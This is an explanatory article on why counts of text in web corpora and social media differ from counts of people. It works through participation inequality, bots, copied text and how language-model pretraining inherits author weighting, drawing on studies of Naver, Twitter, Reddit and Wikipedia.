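# Prolific authors, bots and copied text: why frequency in web corpora is not a count of people

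## How can a count of text differ from a count of people?

A web corpus is a large collection of text that programs called crawlers copy from public web pages. Developers train language models on such corpora, and social scientists search them, along with collections of social media posts, for evidence of what people think. An opinion that appears a million times influences a model more, and looks more widespread to a researcher, than one that appears ten times. But those million appearances could come from a million people, a thousand people who each posted a thousand times, or one program that posts around the clock.

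Most open corpora for language models start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web. Paris et al. (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, list nine of them, including C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, and note that their makers mainly compete on how they filter the same raw material. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the archive at over 300 billion pages and a typical model's training set at between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words that the model reads and predicts). None of these figures is a count of people. The archive identifies a page by its address and host. A user of the archive has to work out from the page itself who wrote it and what else that person wrote, which may not be possible.

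### Population share, writer share and text share

There are three ways to measure how common a view is. The *population share* is the fraction of all the people concerned, including those who never write, who hold it. The *writer share* is the fraction of people with writing in the corpus who hold it. The *text share* is the fraction of the corpus that expresses it, which depends on whether we count posts or tokens. Someone who writes a few long essays contributes a larger share of the tokens than of the posts.

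A good opinion poll estimates the population share. Dividing the number of hits in a corpus search by the number of documents gives the text share, which is easy to misreport as the population share. Oswald, Schulz, Hertwig and colleagues, in *The Tip of the Iceberg*, argue that both ordinary users and scholars make this mistake with political content on social media, where a small active minority writes most of what anyone sees. Even the writer share of a web corpus can mislead because, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* points out, Common Crawl omits pages that require a login and so misses a lot of social media.

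A person can also write something without endorsing it. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,129 people's tweets with their survey answers and found that annotators almost never recognised those who had answered neutrally.

### A town of 1,000 people

A hypothetical town has 1,000 people who disagree about a proposal. Over a year, 900 of them write nothing about it, 90 write 10 posts each, and 10 write 910 posts each. View A is support for the proposal. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that people who hold A express it in every post and that nobody else ever does.

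| Group | People | Posts each | Posts in total | People who hold A | Posts for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 900 | 0 | 0 | 272 | 0 |
| Light writers | 90 | 10 | 900 | 20 | 200 |
| Heavy writers | 10 | 910 | 9,100 | 8 | 7,280 |
| Whole town | 1,000 | | 10,000 | 300 | 7,480 |

A's population share is 30% (300 out of 1,000), its writer share is 28% (28 out of 100), and its text share is 74.8% (7,480 out of 10,000). Fewer than a third of the townspeople hold this view, but it has a majority of nearly three to one in the corpus.

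The numbers are made up, but real data show a similar pattern. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper (2015), in *Wisdom of the Crowd or Wisdom of a Few?*, found that in Twitter data from 2009, 71% of users posted nothing in three months and 2.4% of the active ones wrote half of the tweets. In the example town, almost all of the error comes from counting posts instead of the people who wrote them. The silent 900 are close to the writers in their opinions, so leaving them out adds only two points of error. In another town, the silent people could differ from the writers by much more.

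### Where the error comes from

The gap has an exact formula. Let $v_i$ be the volume of text that person $i$ writes (zero for the silent), and let $x_i$ be 1 if that person holds the view and 0 otherwise. The text share is the volume from people who hold the view divided by the total volume. Dividing top and bottom by the number of people turns both sums into averages:

$$\text{text share} = \frac{\sum_i v_i x_i}{\sum_i v_i} = \frac{\text{mean}(vx)}{\text{mean}(v)}$$

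The covariance of two quantities measures whether they rise and fall together, and its definition is $\text{Cov}(v,x) = \text{mean}(vx) - \text{mean}(v)\,\text{mean}(x)$. Solving that for $\text{mean}(vx)$ and substituting gives

$$\text{text share} = \text{mean}(x) + \frac{\text{Cov}(v,x)}{\text{mean}(v)}$$

and $\text{mean}(x)$ is just the population share. In the town, $\text{mean}(v)$ is 10 posts and $\text{mean}(vx)$ is 7.48, so the covariance is 7.48 − 10 × 0.3 = 4.48. Dividing by 10 gives an error of 44.8 points, which is what separates 30% from 74.8%.

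In this example, people who hold A write 24.9 posts each on average, including those who post nothing, and everyone else averages 3.6. A's share of the text matches its share of the population exactly when those two averages are equal, however unequal the writing is within each group.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a more general form of this formula for weighted samples, in which each respondent's answer is given a weight. He stressed that the formula holds for any dataset, however the data were collected, because it is pure algebra. Survey statisticians choose weights that they hope will make the covariance small, whereas writers in a corpus set their own weights by how much they post.

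The weight can also be something other than volume. Alipourfard, Nettasinghe and colleagues (2019), in *Friendship Paradox Biases Perceptions in Directed Networks*, used the same identity with number of followers in place of $v$, to explain why some topics look more popular in a Twitter feed than they are. In their sample 3.1% of people had used the hashtag #ferguson, but among the accounts that an average user followed, the figure was 12.1%. (That second number averages over readers, which makes it a close relative of the identity and not a direct application.)

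How strong does the link between volume and view have to be? Weaker than one might guess. Rewriting the covariance in terms of the correlation $\rho$ between $v$ and $x$ gives

$$\text{text share} - \text{population share} = \rho \times \frac{\text{sd}(v)}{\text{mean}(v)} \times \text{sd}(x)$$

where sd is the standard deviation. In the town, $\rho$ is only 0.108, a correlation that most social scientists would call weak. But the standard deviation of volume is 9.05 times its mean, and that factor multiplies the weak correlation into an error of 44.8 points. Meng's version of the formula makes it possible to split the factor in two. Silence alone accounts for a factor of 3: if the 100 writers had all posted equally, the same correlation would have produced an error of about 15 points. Inequality among the writers raises the factor from 3 to 9.05.

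Collecting more of the same text does not correct this. If everyone in the town posted ten times as much, every $v_i$ would grow tenfold and the text share would still be 74.8%. Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election, where survey data suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it to pollsters. With a correlation that small, the answers of 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400. By the same comparison of squared errors, the town's 10,000 posts are as accurate as a random sample of about one person.

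### Concentration without any lean

Now suppose that how much people write is unrelated to their view. Each writer in the town has a 30% chance of holding A, whether they post 10 times or 910 times. Averaged over many such towns, the text share matches the share of people who hold A. In any single town it can still be far off, because ten people write 91% of the posts. If one heavy writer changes their mind, the text share moves by 9.1 points, compared with 0.1 points for a light writer.

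The *effective number of authors* puts a figure on this loss of precision. If the fraction of people who hold the view is $p$ and authors form their views independently, the variance of the text share is $p(1-p)\sum v_i^2 / (\sum v_i)^2$. With $m$ authors who all write the same amount, the variance would be $p(1-p)/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$:

$$m = \frac{(\sum_i v_i)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

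For the town this is 10,000² divided by (90 × 10² + 10 × 910²), or 100,000,000 / 8,290,000, which is about 12. The 100 writers therefore give an estimate about as precise as 12 equally productive writers would. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is then about 13 percentage points. It would be 4.6 points if the 100 had written equal amounts. A researcher who treated the 10,000 posts as coming from 10,000 independent people would calculate 0.46 points, understating the standard error by a factor of almost thirty.

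This quantity also comes from survey statistics, where it is called Kish's effective sample size. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) uses the same formula for weighted regressions, with each data point's weight in place of an author's volume. *weightflow* (2026), which describes a software package for survey weighting, gives an equivalent formula that divides the number of respondents by one plus the squared ratio of the weights' standard deviation to their mean. For the town's writers that ratio is 2.7, so the effective sample size is 100 / (1 + 7.29), again about 12.

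Kish's formula assumes that the weights are uncorrelated with the answers, as *balance* (2023), the description of another weighting package, points out. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* that the formula measures the precision lost to uneven weights but not selection bias. The figure of 12 is therefore too optimistic for the town, because heavy writers in the example are very different from everyone else. The formula also assumes that people's answers are independent, which is doubtful for web text. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper found that the most active users were also densely connected to one another, and people who read each other all day may not form their opinions independently.

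In the town described, a researcher who knows the true population share can tell that the heavy writers' lean is not just chance, because the error of 44.8 points is more than three times the standard error. A smaller lean is harder to tell from chance. If ten heavy writers are drawn at random from a population where 30% hold A, at least five of them will hold it about 15% of the time. With five, the text share is near 48%, even though how much people write has no underlying connection to their view, and a researcher who has only the corpus would see an evenly divided town.

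### Why language models inherit the weighting

A language model starts its training with *pretraining*, in which it learns, in the description of Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, to predict what comes next in a document. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it incurs a loss that depends on the probability it gave to the token that really follows. The usual choice, which the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) sets out, is the cross-entropy loss: the negative logarithm of that probability. A probability of one half costs 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. Training adjusts the model to bring down the average over all $T$ tokens:

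$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{preceding tokens})$$

Nothing in this expression refers to authors, but one can sort the terms by who wrote them. If author $i$ wrote $T_i$ tokens and the model's average loss on those tokens is $L_i$, then

$$L = \sum_i \frac{T_i}{T}\, L_i$$

Each author is weighted by their share of the tokens. If the town's posts are all the same length, the ten heavy writers supply 91% of the tokens and the 900 silent people supply none.

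Suppose every post in the town begins with the same words, "On the proposal, I am", and continues with either "for" or "against". A model that gives "for" the probability $q$ has an average loss at that position of $-0.748 \log q - 0.252 \log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q = 0.748$. The best predictor of this corpus therefore reproduces the text share. The 30% does not appear in the loss, so further training on the same posts would not recover it. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) compares this to the old problem of a survey's sampling frame, the list from which pollsters draw respondents: views that circulate widely online are more likely to shape a model's output than views that people voice offline.

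Developers sometimes choose not to weight text by length. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two ways to average loss in later stages of training, where models learn from complete responses. In its example, one response has 5 tokens and a total loss of 14, and the other has 10 tokens and a total loss of 19. Averaging over all 15 tokens gives 2.2. Averaging within each response first gives 2.8 and 1.9, and the average of those is 2.35, so the two responses count equally.

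As it stands, the same trick would not make authors count equally in pretraining. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) explains that in the main stage of pretraining, each training sequence is a packed window containing several short documents or a slice of a long one. When all windows are full and the same length, averaging per window is the same as averaging per token.

*Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes how DeepMind sampled text for its language model Gopher. Within each part of the corpus, the developers picked documents uniformly at random and took an extract of limited length from each, so a book was no more likely to be picked than a short article. This reduces the effect of document length, but a person who writes 910 posts still counts as 910 documents, so the method would not change the result in the town.

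### One corpus, many voices

A model predicts the next token from the preceding text, which often contains many clues about the writer. If a post opens with the pet phrases of one of the two heavy writers who don't support the proposal, the best prediction for the next word is "against", whatever each side's share of the overall text. This is a good objection to the idea that a model simply absorbs the view that takes up the most text.

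Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this idea in a small experiment. He generated an encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles by three types of author in equal numbers. One type believed one set of propositions, another believed a different set, and the third believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. He then trained a small language model on the articles without author labels.

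The model kept the three types of author distinct instead of blending them. Of the articles it generated, 31% were consistent with the first type, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the type that believed everything. By the fifth token of an article, a linear classifier could identify the author's type from the model's internal state with 98% accuracy. Andreas could also steer the model toward the first type by fixing its starting state to the average for that type, after which 89% of the output matched it.

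This is a toy experiment, and Andreas says that real models infer their authors less cleanly. Even taken at face value, the result only partly solves the weighting problem. The voices stayed separate, but each made up about a third of the output, matching its share of the training data. If one type had written 91% of the articles, about 91% of the unprompted output would probably be in that type's voice. The model uses context to determine which voice to continue, but when the context gives little information about the writer, the voice depends on how much text each type wrote.

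The separation also seems to be incomplete in practice. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compared copies of the same model that had followed different lines of reasoning, and found that the beliefs inferred from one copy still helped to predict the behaviour of another. Some of what a model takes to be true therefore seems to carry over between contexts. Most people also never encounter the full range of voices because, according to Marks and colleagues, later training refines one character, the assistant, out of the many that pretraining made available. Experiments are needed to determine how much the text share affects that character, because the algebra can't settle it.

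### What drives volume and head count apart

Prolific people are the simplest cause of the difference, and the only one in the town. Each is one person with a large $v_i$, so the identity applies unchanged.

Automated posts are harder to handle because a program has no view and isn't a member of the population. One can assign its posts to whoever runs it, who then becomes a single person with a very large volume, or treat them as text with nobody behind it. Either way, they count toward the text share. If one program in the town posts 10,000 times against the proposal, the text share of A drops from 74.8% to 37.4%, though nobody has changed their mind. The new figure is much closer to the true 30%. Two distortions can cancel, so a plausible text share is no evidence that either is absent.

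Copying raises the count of a text without its author doing any more writing. News sites reprint agency stories, shops paste in the manufacturer's description, and every page of a website may carry the same legal notice. Web crawls also revisit many of the same addresses. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages, of which only 0.7 billion were at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. A developer who pools several crawls without removing repeats may therefore count the same page once for each crawl that includes it.

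## How unequally is online writing spread among its authors?

The best-known answer is the 90-9-1 rule of thumb, under which 90% of an online community's users only read, 9% write occasionally, and 1% write almost everything. Jakob Nielsen, a web usability consultant, popularised it in his column *Participation Inequality* (2006). He credited the first close study of the pattern to Will Hill, a colleague at Bell Communications Research in the early 1990s. Hill also studied Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, with Whittaker and Terveen. They collected 2.15 million messages that 659,450 people had posted to 500 groups over six months. The average was just over three messages per person, but a small minority wrote a large proportion of the total.

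Real communities fit the rule less well than the town of 1,000 people in the previous section, which follows it exactly. Nielsen wrote only that participation "more or less" follows the rule, and Kim and Noh (2026), in *Disproportionate Voices*, note that no one has rigorously tested it.

The rule is vague about how much of the text the most active users write, which is what matters most for a corpus. "Almost everything" could mean 60% or 99%. The rule also combines how many people stay silent with how unequally the others write, which can vary independently. If the silent 90% are left out, the rule implies that the top tenth of writers produce nearly all of the text, whereas most of the measurements below put their share between 50% and 80%. Finally, the rule applies to one community at a time. Someone who only reads on ten sites may write constantly on an eleventh, so it doesn't follow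 that 90% of internet users write nothing.

### Lorenz, Gini and Palma

For a more exact measure, researchers borrow tools from the study of income. To draw a *Lorenz curve*, they rank people from least to most prolific, then plot the fraction of the text written by the least prolific 10%, 20% and so on, up to everyone. If everyone writes the same amount, the curve is a straight diagonal line. The more unequal the writing, the further the curve falls below the diagonal.

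The *Gini index* is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. It is 0 when everyone writes equally and approaches 1 when one person writes everything. It can also be calculated without drawing anything. If person $i$ writes $x_i$ posts, there are $n$ people, and the mean is $\mu$, then

$$G = \frac{1}{2n^2\mu}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|$$

which is the average gap between two people, divided by twice the mean.

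In a town of 100 writers, where 90 have written 10 posts each and 10 have written 910 each, the mean is 100 posts. The Gini index starts from the sum of the differences in post count over all ordered pairs of writers. Only pairs with one writer from each group differ, and there are 2 × 90 × 10 = 1,800 of these, each with a gap of 900 posts, for a total of 1,620,000. Dividing by twice the number of writers squared times the mean, or 2 × 100² × 100 = 2,000,000, gives a Gini index of 0.81.

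The *Palma ratio* divides the share of the top 10% by the share of the bottom 40%. In the town, the top 10% of writers wrote 91% of the posts and the bottom 40% wrote 4%, so the ratio is about 23.

Both measures depend on whether we count people who write nothing. If they make up a fraction $s$ of the population, the Gini index for everyone is $s + (1-s)G$, where $G$ is the index among writers. For the whole town that is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.81, or about 0.98. The Palma ratio is undefined for the whole town, because the bottom 40% wrote nothing and the denominator is zero.

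Two communities can also have the same Gini index even if their writing is divided very differently, as Kim and Noh point out. Suppose half the people in a community of 1,000 write equal amounts and the other half write nothing. In another community of 1,000, 10 people write 51% of the text and the other 990 write the rest, with equal shares within each group. The Gini index is 0.5 in both, but the effective number of authors, the measure of precision from the previous section, is 500 in the first community and about 38 in the second. The Gini index alone is therefore a poor guide to how far a corpus depends on a few people.

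### Thirteen years of comments on Naver News

One of the largest measurements comes from Naver News, South Korea's dominant news aggregator. Kim and Noh, who were mainly interested in hostile language, collected 260 million comments posted by 6.2 million users from January 2008 to September 2020. The comments appeared under each day's 30 most-read articles in each of six topics. Because readers comment on Naver itself instead of on each newspaper's site, the researchers could follow the same account across 141 news outlets. Their tool captured only the most visible top-level comments and missed nested replies. They also checked the most active 1% of users for repetitive, bot-like commenting and judged it too rare to change the results.

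On average over the years, the most active 10% of commenters wrote 50.11% of the comments and the least active 40% wrote 14.99%, which gives a Palma ratio of 3.3. The second percentage is less certain than the first, because Kim and Noh (2025) gave it as the share of the bottom 50% in an earlier version of the paper.

Heavy commenters tend to remain heavy commenters. Of the people in the top 10% in a given month, 64.2% were in the top 10% again the next month. The share who stayed without a break was 38.6% for three months, 24.1% for six, and 13.1% for a whole year. If everyone in the group had the same 64.2% chance of staying each month, only about 0.5% would last the year, so the top 10% must include a core of long-term members and many people who stay only briefly. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper found similar stability on Facebook, where more than 70% of the first year's top writers were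 still top writers after three years.

On Naver, concentration also varies by topic. It was highest for politics, followed by society and the economy, and lower for lifestyle and culture and for technology and science. It also rose with an article's readership, although a larger audience might be expected to bring in more voices. Kim and Noh suggest that very active users repeatedly take the visible positions under popular stories. In the earlier version of the paper, they also found that concentration increased in the weeks before the 2012 presidential election and before the impeachment of President Park Geun-hye in 2016. It seems to have stayed high through the 2017 election. Comments on widely read political news at tense moments, which a student of public opinion would most want to read, therefore depend most on a few people.

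### Other platforms

Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper measured concentration as the smallest share of users who produced half of the content. This share was about 7% among Facebook users in New Orleans who posted at least once over three years. For Twitter it was 2.4%, as mentioned in the previous section.

More recent data from X (formerly Twitter) cover Community Notes, a programme in which volunteers write short notes that add context to other people's posts. According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), the top 1% of note authors wrote 28% of the notes and the top 10% wrote 58%, with a Gini index of 0.68. These figures may not carry over to ordinary posts, because notes take more effort to write and the volunteers have chosen to take part.

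Reddit is divided into forums called subreddits, so communities of different sizes can be compared under the same rules. Machado, Pacheco and colleagues (2025), in *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities*, found that 60% of the comments in a small subreddit might come from 40% of its users, while in a large one the same share often comes from 20% or fewer. Inequality, as measured by the Gini index, rises with subreddit size, but more slowly among the very largest. Large subreddits supply more text than small ones, so a sample of comments from all of Reddit will come mostly from the more unequal communities. Not all of this activity is human, since a few accounts posted around ten million comments a month, or about four per second.

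Most people who edit Wikipedia do so only once. *Teams without teams* (2026) examined 52,437 English articles on medicine and removed the edits of 1,464 bots, which left 10.4 million edits by about 1.9 million editors. Around two-thirds of the editors had made a single edit, and more than 90% had made five or fewer. The average is 5.4 edits per editor, and those with five or fewer edits can account for only about 2 of that 5.4. The remaining editors, fewer than 10% of the total, must therefore have made at least roughly 60% of the edits.

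The same inequality appears outside medicine and in languages other than English. *Global Patterns of Knowledge* (2025) used edits from over 150 language editions to draw Lorenz curves for science, cooking, conspiracy theories and controversial subjects. A small group of editors dominated each genre. An older analysis, quoted in *The elites and bourgeoisie*, put the Gini index between 0.80 and 0.85 in the ten largest editions.

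### Does the inequality last?

A single measurement might reflect an unusual moment on a platform. Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, checked for this in eight datasets. Four came from X and covered a climate summit, the war in Ukraine, NASA and the television series *Game of Thrones*. Three came from YouTube, and one from Gab, a network with much looser moderation. They divided each dataset into five-day windows and, for each window, calculated several measures of inequality in the number of posts users wrote and the likes and replies they received.

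The ordinary Gini index was of little use here because its values cluster near 1 when distributions are extremely unequal. Pecile and colleagues therefore calculated it on $\log(x+1)$ instead of $x$, which shrinks the largest values. Many of the results were still close to 1. They changed little over time, and datasets from the same platform had similar results even when their topics were unrelated. Pecile and colleagues conclude that the inequality is structural, meaning that it comes from how such platforms work and not from particular events or subjects.

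This supports the claim that inequality stays high, but not that it stays constant. Inequality in the number of posts had a statistically significant trend in seven of the eight datasets. It rose on Gab, in the climate dataset and in two of the YouTube datasets, and fell in the other three datasets from X. The test that Pecile and colleagues used measures how consistently a series moves in one direction, so even a slight drift can be statistically significant. The YouTube data also cover a few thousand channels at most, a narrow group compared with everyone who writes on the site.

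Pecile and colleagues also found that the likes and replies people received were more unequal than the number of posts they wrote, so studies of attention online tend to overstate how concentrated the writing is. In some of the five-day windows, the posting counts did not have the long tail of extreme values that the other measures had. The researchers think five days may be too short for the extreme posters to stand out. If so, studies of short periods understate the concentration.

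### Why published percentages disagree

Depending on the study, about half of the text comes from the top 1%, the top 7% or the top 10% of authors. Much of this variation is because the studies counted different things.

A percentage of users may refer to everyone who visits a site, everyone with an account, or everyone who wrote something. In the Twitter data of Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper, 294,230 people wrote half of the tweets over three months. They were 2.4% of those who tweeted but only 0.7% of all 42 million accounts. The choice makes an even larger difference on Wikipedia. Rutherford (2014), in *The few who write Wikipedia*, reported that 10,000 editors and more than 850 bots had made 45% of all edits in English. The bots made 12%, which leaves a third of all edits to the 10,000 editors. These editors were about 0.05% of the 20.6 million registered accounts, which include every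 username created and then abandoned, and 0.001% of the site's more than a billion readers.

Asia Business Daily's *'120,000 Daily' Who Writes Naver News Comments?* reports that between 80,000 and 120,000 people commented on Naver News each day in May 2024, when Naver had around 40 million users a month. The daily commenters equalled 0.2% to 0.3% of monthly users, far below the 10% of contributors that the 90-9-1 rule predicts, but more people would have commented at least once over the whole month.

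**The period.** The longer a study runs, the smaller the percentage of people who wrote half of the text. The Twitter data of Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper show this clearly:

| Period | People who tweeted | People who wrote half of the tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 4.0 million | 232,000 | 5.8% |
| 3 weeks | 6.4 million | 255,000 | 4.0% |
| 1 month | 6.9 million | 257,000 | 3.7% |
| 3 months | 12.2 million | 294,000 | 2.4% |

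The number of people who tweeted tripled between the first row and the last, but the group that wrote half of the tweets grew by only 27%. A longer period adds many people who post once or twice and leave, while most of the heavy writers were already posting at the start.

The same effect is much stronger on Naver. The 50.11% for the top 10% comes from groups that Kim and Noh formed afresh each month. They do not report shares for the full 13 years, but one can estimate them from a sample that they drew to study hostile language. They took 1% of the comments from each of three groups of users. This produced 1,336,325 comments from the top 1%, 635,515 from the next 9%, and 28,919 from the bottom 40%. Multiplying by 100 and dividing by the total of 260.2 million gives the second row of this table:

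| How users are ranked | Top 1% | Top 10% | Bottom 40% | Palma ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each month, averaged | | 50% | 15% | 3.3 |
| Over the whole period (estimate) | 51% | 76% | 1% | 68 |

The estimate assumes that the ranking behind the sample covered the whole period, and the numbers fit that assumption. The bottom 40% of 6.17 million users is 2.47 million people, so 2.9 million comments would be about 1.2 each. Kim and Noh write that people in this group typically posted only once or twice. Under a monthly ranking, the bottom 40% should have supplied around 15% of the comments instead of 1%.

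The top 10% of commenters in a month and the top 1% over the whole period each wrote half of the comments, but the two groups are closer in size than the percentages suggest. The paper's figures on persistence imply that an average month had about 230,000 commenters, so its top 10% was about 23,000 people. The top 1% for the whole period was about 62,000 people, who wrote more than 2,000 comments each.

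Other figures for Naver differ. Kim and Noh also calculated how far the top 1% exceeded the average commenter within each topic, and their results imply that the top 1% wrote between 24% and 31% of the comments, depending on the topic. Voronoi, a data visualisation site, cites a 2020 analysis by the broadcaster SBS in which the top 1% wrote 25% of comments and the top 10% wrote 73%. These figures could all be correct, but they are hard to interpret without knowing the base and period for each percentage.

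For someone who uses the whole archive as a corpus, the whole-period shares are the relevant ones. They set an upper limit on the effective number of authors. Even if everyone within each group had written the same amount, the 6.2 million commenters would be equivalent to only about 227,000 equally productive ones, or 3.7% of their actual number. For the town's writers the figure was 12%.

With 227,000 effective authors, the standard error of a text share would be about 0.1 percentage points. With a tenth as many, it would be about 0.3. Chance is therefore a minor problem in an archive of this size, although it matters for a single article, which attracted 324 comments on average. If heavy writers favored one view, that would distort text shares far more. For the commenters alone, the previous section's formula gives a standard deviation of volume at least 5.1 times the mean. If half of the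 commenters held a view, a correlation of just 0.05 between holding it and writing more would push its text share at least 13 percentage points above its writer share.

Studies count posts, comments, edits, articles or words, and a person can rank high on one and low on another. Rutherford found that 3,000 editors had created 55% of the articles on English Wikipedia, and that edits were much less concentrated. But creating an article can mean writing one sentence that others later expand into thousands of words.

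### Who writes Wikipedia?

A dispute about Wikipedia in the 2000s centred on the choice of unit. Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder, expected the usual pattern of 20% of the people doing 80% of the work. He counted edits and found them far more concentrated, with 0.7% of users (524 people) making over half of them and the most active 2% making nearly three-quarters. He concluded that a small community, whose members all knew one another, wrote most of the encyclopedia.

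Aaron Swartz, a programmer and Wikipedia editor, objected that edits are a poor measure of writing, because a person can make a hundred edits by correcting the format of dates and only one by writing a long new section. Swartz instead counted how many letters each person had contributed to the text of an article. *Mixing Oil and Water*, a blog post about the design of collaborative websites, quotes his results. Of the top ten contributors in his example, only two had registered accounts, and six had made fewer than 25 edits to the entire site, including one who had made a single edit. When he counted edits, he got the same answer as Wales, who had also counted edits. He concluded that insiders make the vast majority of the edits but outsiders provide nearly all of the content.

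Swartz showed convincingly that the ranking can reverse. His broader conclusion needs evidence from more than a few articles, and it seems to conflict with Rutherford's finding that a small group started most of the articles. Both could be true if insiders create short articles that outsiders then expand.

The current text of Wikipedia contains only the words that survived editing, so Swartz's unit is closer than Wales's count of edits to what a language model trained on that text learns from. The figures for the other platforms also need caution, because they count posts, comments or notes, while the training loss weights authors by tokens. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper argue that length makes little difference on Twitter, where the limit at the time was 140 characters. Forums and blogs have no such limit, so their tokens may be more or less concentrated among authors than their posts.

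## Do the people who write most differ from everyone else?

When some people write much more than others, a trait's share of the text systematically overstates or understates its share of people only if the prolific writers differ from the rest in that trait. Researchers have to check this for each trait, because the answer varies. Heavy commenters on Naver News are clearly more hostile than light ones, while on Wikipedia occasional contributors seem to behave worse. Most of the evidence is about conduct rather than opinion, because a classifier can recognise an insult from the text alone, but finding out what silent people think takes a survey.

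### Hostility on Naver

Kim and Noh measured hostility by running KC-Electra, a language model trained on Korean online comments, on their samples from three groups of commenters. The model classified comments as civil, uncivil (profanity and personal attacks) or hateful (abuse of a social group, such as people of a particular religion, region or gender).

| Commenters, by activity | Civil | Uncivil | Hateful |
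|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 40% | 61.0% | 33.2% | 5.8% |
| Top 10%, without the top 1% | 44.2% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
| Top 1% | 40.0% | 44.8% | 15.2% |

Hateful comments are 2.6 times as common among the most active 1% of commenters as among the least active 40%. Most of the drop in civility occurs below the top 1%, who are only about four points less civil than the next 9%. Kim and Noh found that the gap also appears within individual topics and is widest in politics, so it isn't explained only by heavy users spending more time on subjects that make everyone angry.

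How much does this distort a count of comments? The researchers did not sample the middle half of commenters, but we can assume that their rates lie somewhere between those of the bottom 40% and the top 10%. Weighting each group by the number of comments it wrote, civil comments make up 42% to 46% of the archive. Weighting by the number of people gives 51% to 59%. Someone who counted comments would conclude that most of what Koreans write under the news is hostile, even though the average commenter is civil more often than not. (This takes over the previous section's assumption that Kim and Noh ranked these groups over the whole 13 years.)

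The classifier's mistakes could affect the comparison. Korean commenters often disguise slurs with abbreviations or altered spellings, which the model can miss, and it may also flag sarcasm or a neutral mention of a group. If heavy users disguise slurs more often, the true gap is larger than the measured one. Four other Korean models gave different overall rates of hate, but in all of them the rate was two to three times as high in the top 1% as in the bottom 40%. They were trained on the same labelled examples, though, so they probably share some errors. The rates are also shares of comments, not of people, so a rate of 15.2% could mean that everyone in the top 1% is hateful now and then, or that a few of them are hateful constantly.

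### Does concentration go with more hostility?

Kim and Noh also tested whether comment sections are more hostile when fewer people write most of the comments. For each of the six topics and each month, they calculated the Palma ratio and a hostility index, which is the average of the three groups' hostility rates, weighted by how much each group wrote. They compared months within the same topic, controlling for anything that affected all topics in the same month. A doubling of the Palma ratio was associated with a 3.9-point increase in the hostility index.

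Some of this link comes from how the index is calculated. When heavy users write a larger share of the comments, they get more weight, so the index rises even if nobody changes how they write. Doubling the Palma ratio from its average of 3.3 cuts the weight of the bottom 40% from about 23% to 13%. With the rates in the table, this change in weight adds around 2 points, or half of the total.

The other half could mean that people write more sharply when a few commenters dominate, but the study is observational, so other explanations are possible. An election could bring out the most committed commenters and make everyone angrier at the same time. A change in how Naver moderates or ranks comments could have the same effects.

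A second analysis split each month's change in the index into the part due to shifts in the groups' shares and the part due to changes in how each group writes. The median contribution from shifts in shares was under 1% in every topic. Kim and Noh conclude that changes in hostility come almost entirely from how active users behave.

The heavy users' share of the comments still matters, even though it hardly moves from month to month and so can't explain much of a monthly change. A share that stays at 50% skews every month's text toward the same kind of person, and the decomposition leaves out that constant skew.

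### Who stays silent?

Naver's comments provide no information about people who only read. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, avoided this problem by recruiting people first and then observing who stayed silent. They found 520 Americans through advertisements on Reddit, assigned them at random to six private subreddits, and asked them to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks in the summer of 2024 and answer a survey every week. Of these participants, 331 wrote a total of 5,819 comments, and the most from one person was 114. The other 189 wrote nothing. Some of these had also ignored the weekly surveys, and the researchers excluded them as absent rather than silent.

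The analysis examined whether people wrote at all separately from how much they wrote. People's perceptions of the group predicted silence, but no demographic characteristic did. Those who stayed silent rated the group as more toxic and polarised, and as less respectful and knowledgeable. Among people who did write, however, seeing the group this way was associated with writing more. Men wrote more than women, and people with a strong interest in politics wrote more than others.

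Oswald and colleagues attribute this to self-selection. They argue that hostility keeps most people from writing a first comment, and that those who write anyway mind it least or are spurred on by it. This is plausible, but the surveys measured these perceptions while the discussions were under way, and someone who has been in twenty arguments has more reason to call a group polarised than someone who left one remark. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the perceptions with an automatic toxicity score for each group's comments, but this is a weak check because the score varies only across six groups.

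Participants who saw a wide gap between their own views and the group's also wrote more, which may be a more important result for anyone counting opinions. Most of the sample was liberal, so a count of comments would probably have overstated dissent. But people whose earlier comments had received more upvotes than downvotes were more active on the following days, which favours whatever view is popular locally. These two effects oppose each other, and it isn't clear which is stronger.

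The experiment also tested two ways to even out participation. In two of the groups, people earned $2 for each day on which they wrote at least one serious comment. The payments reduced inequality significantly, but not by much for such a strong incentive. In two other groups, participants saw reminders to stay civil, and the researchers switched on Reddit's automatic moderation filters.

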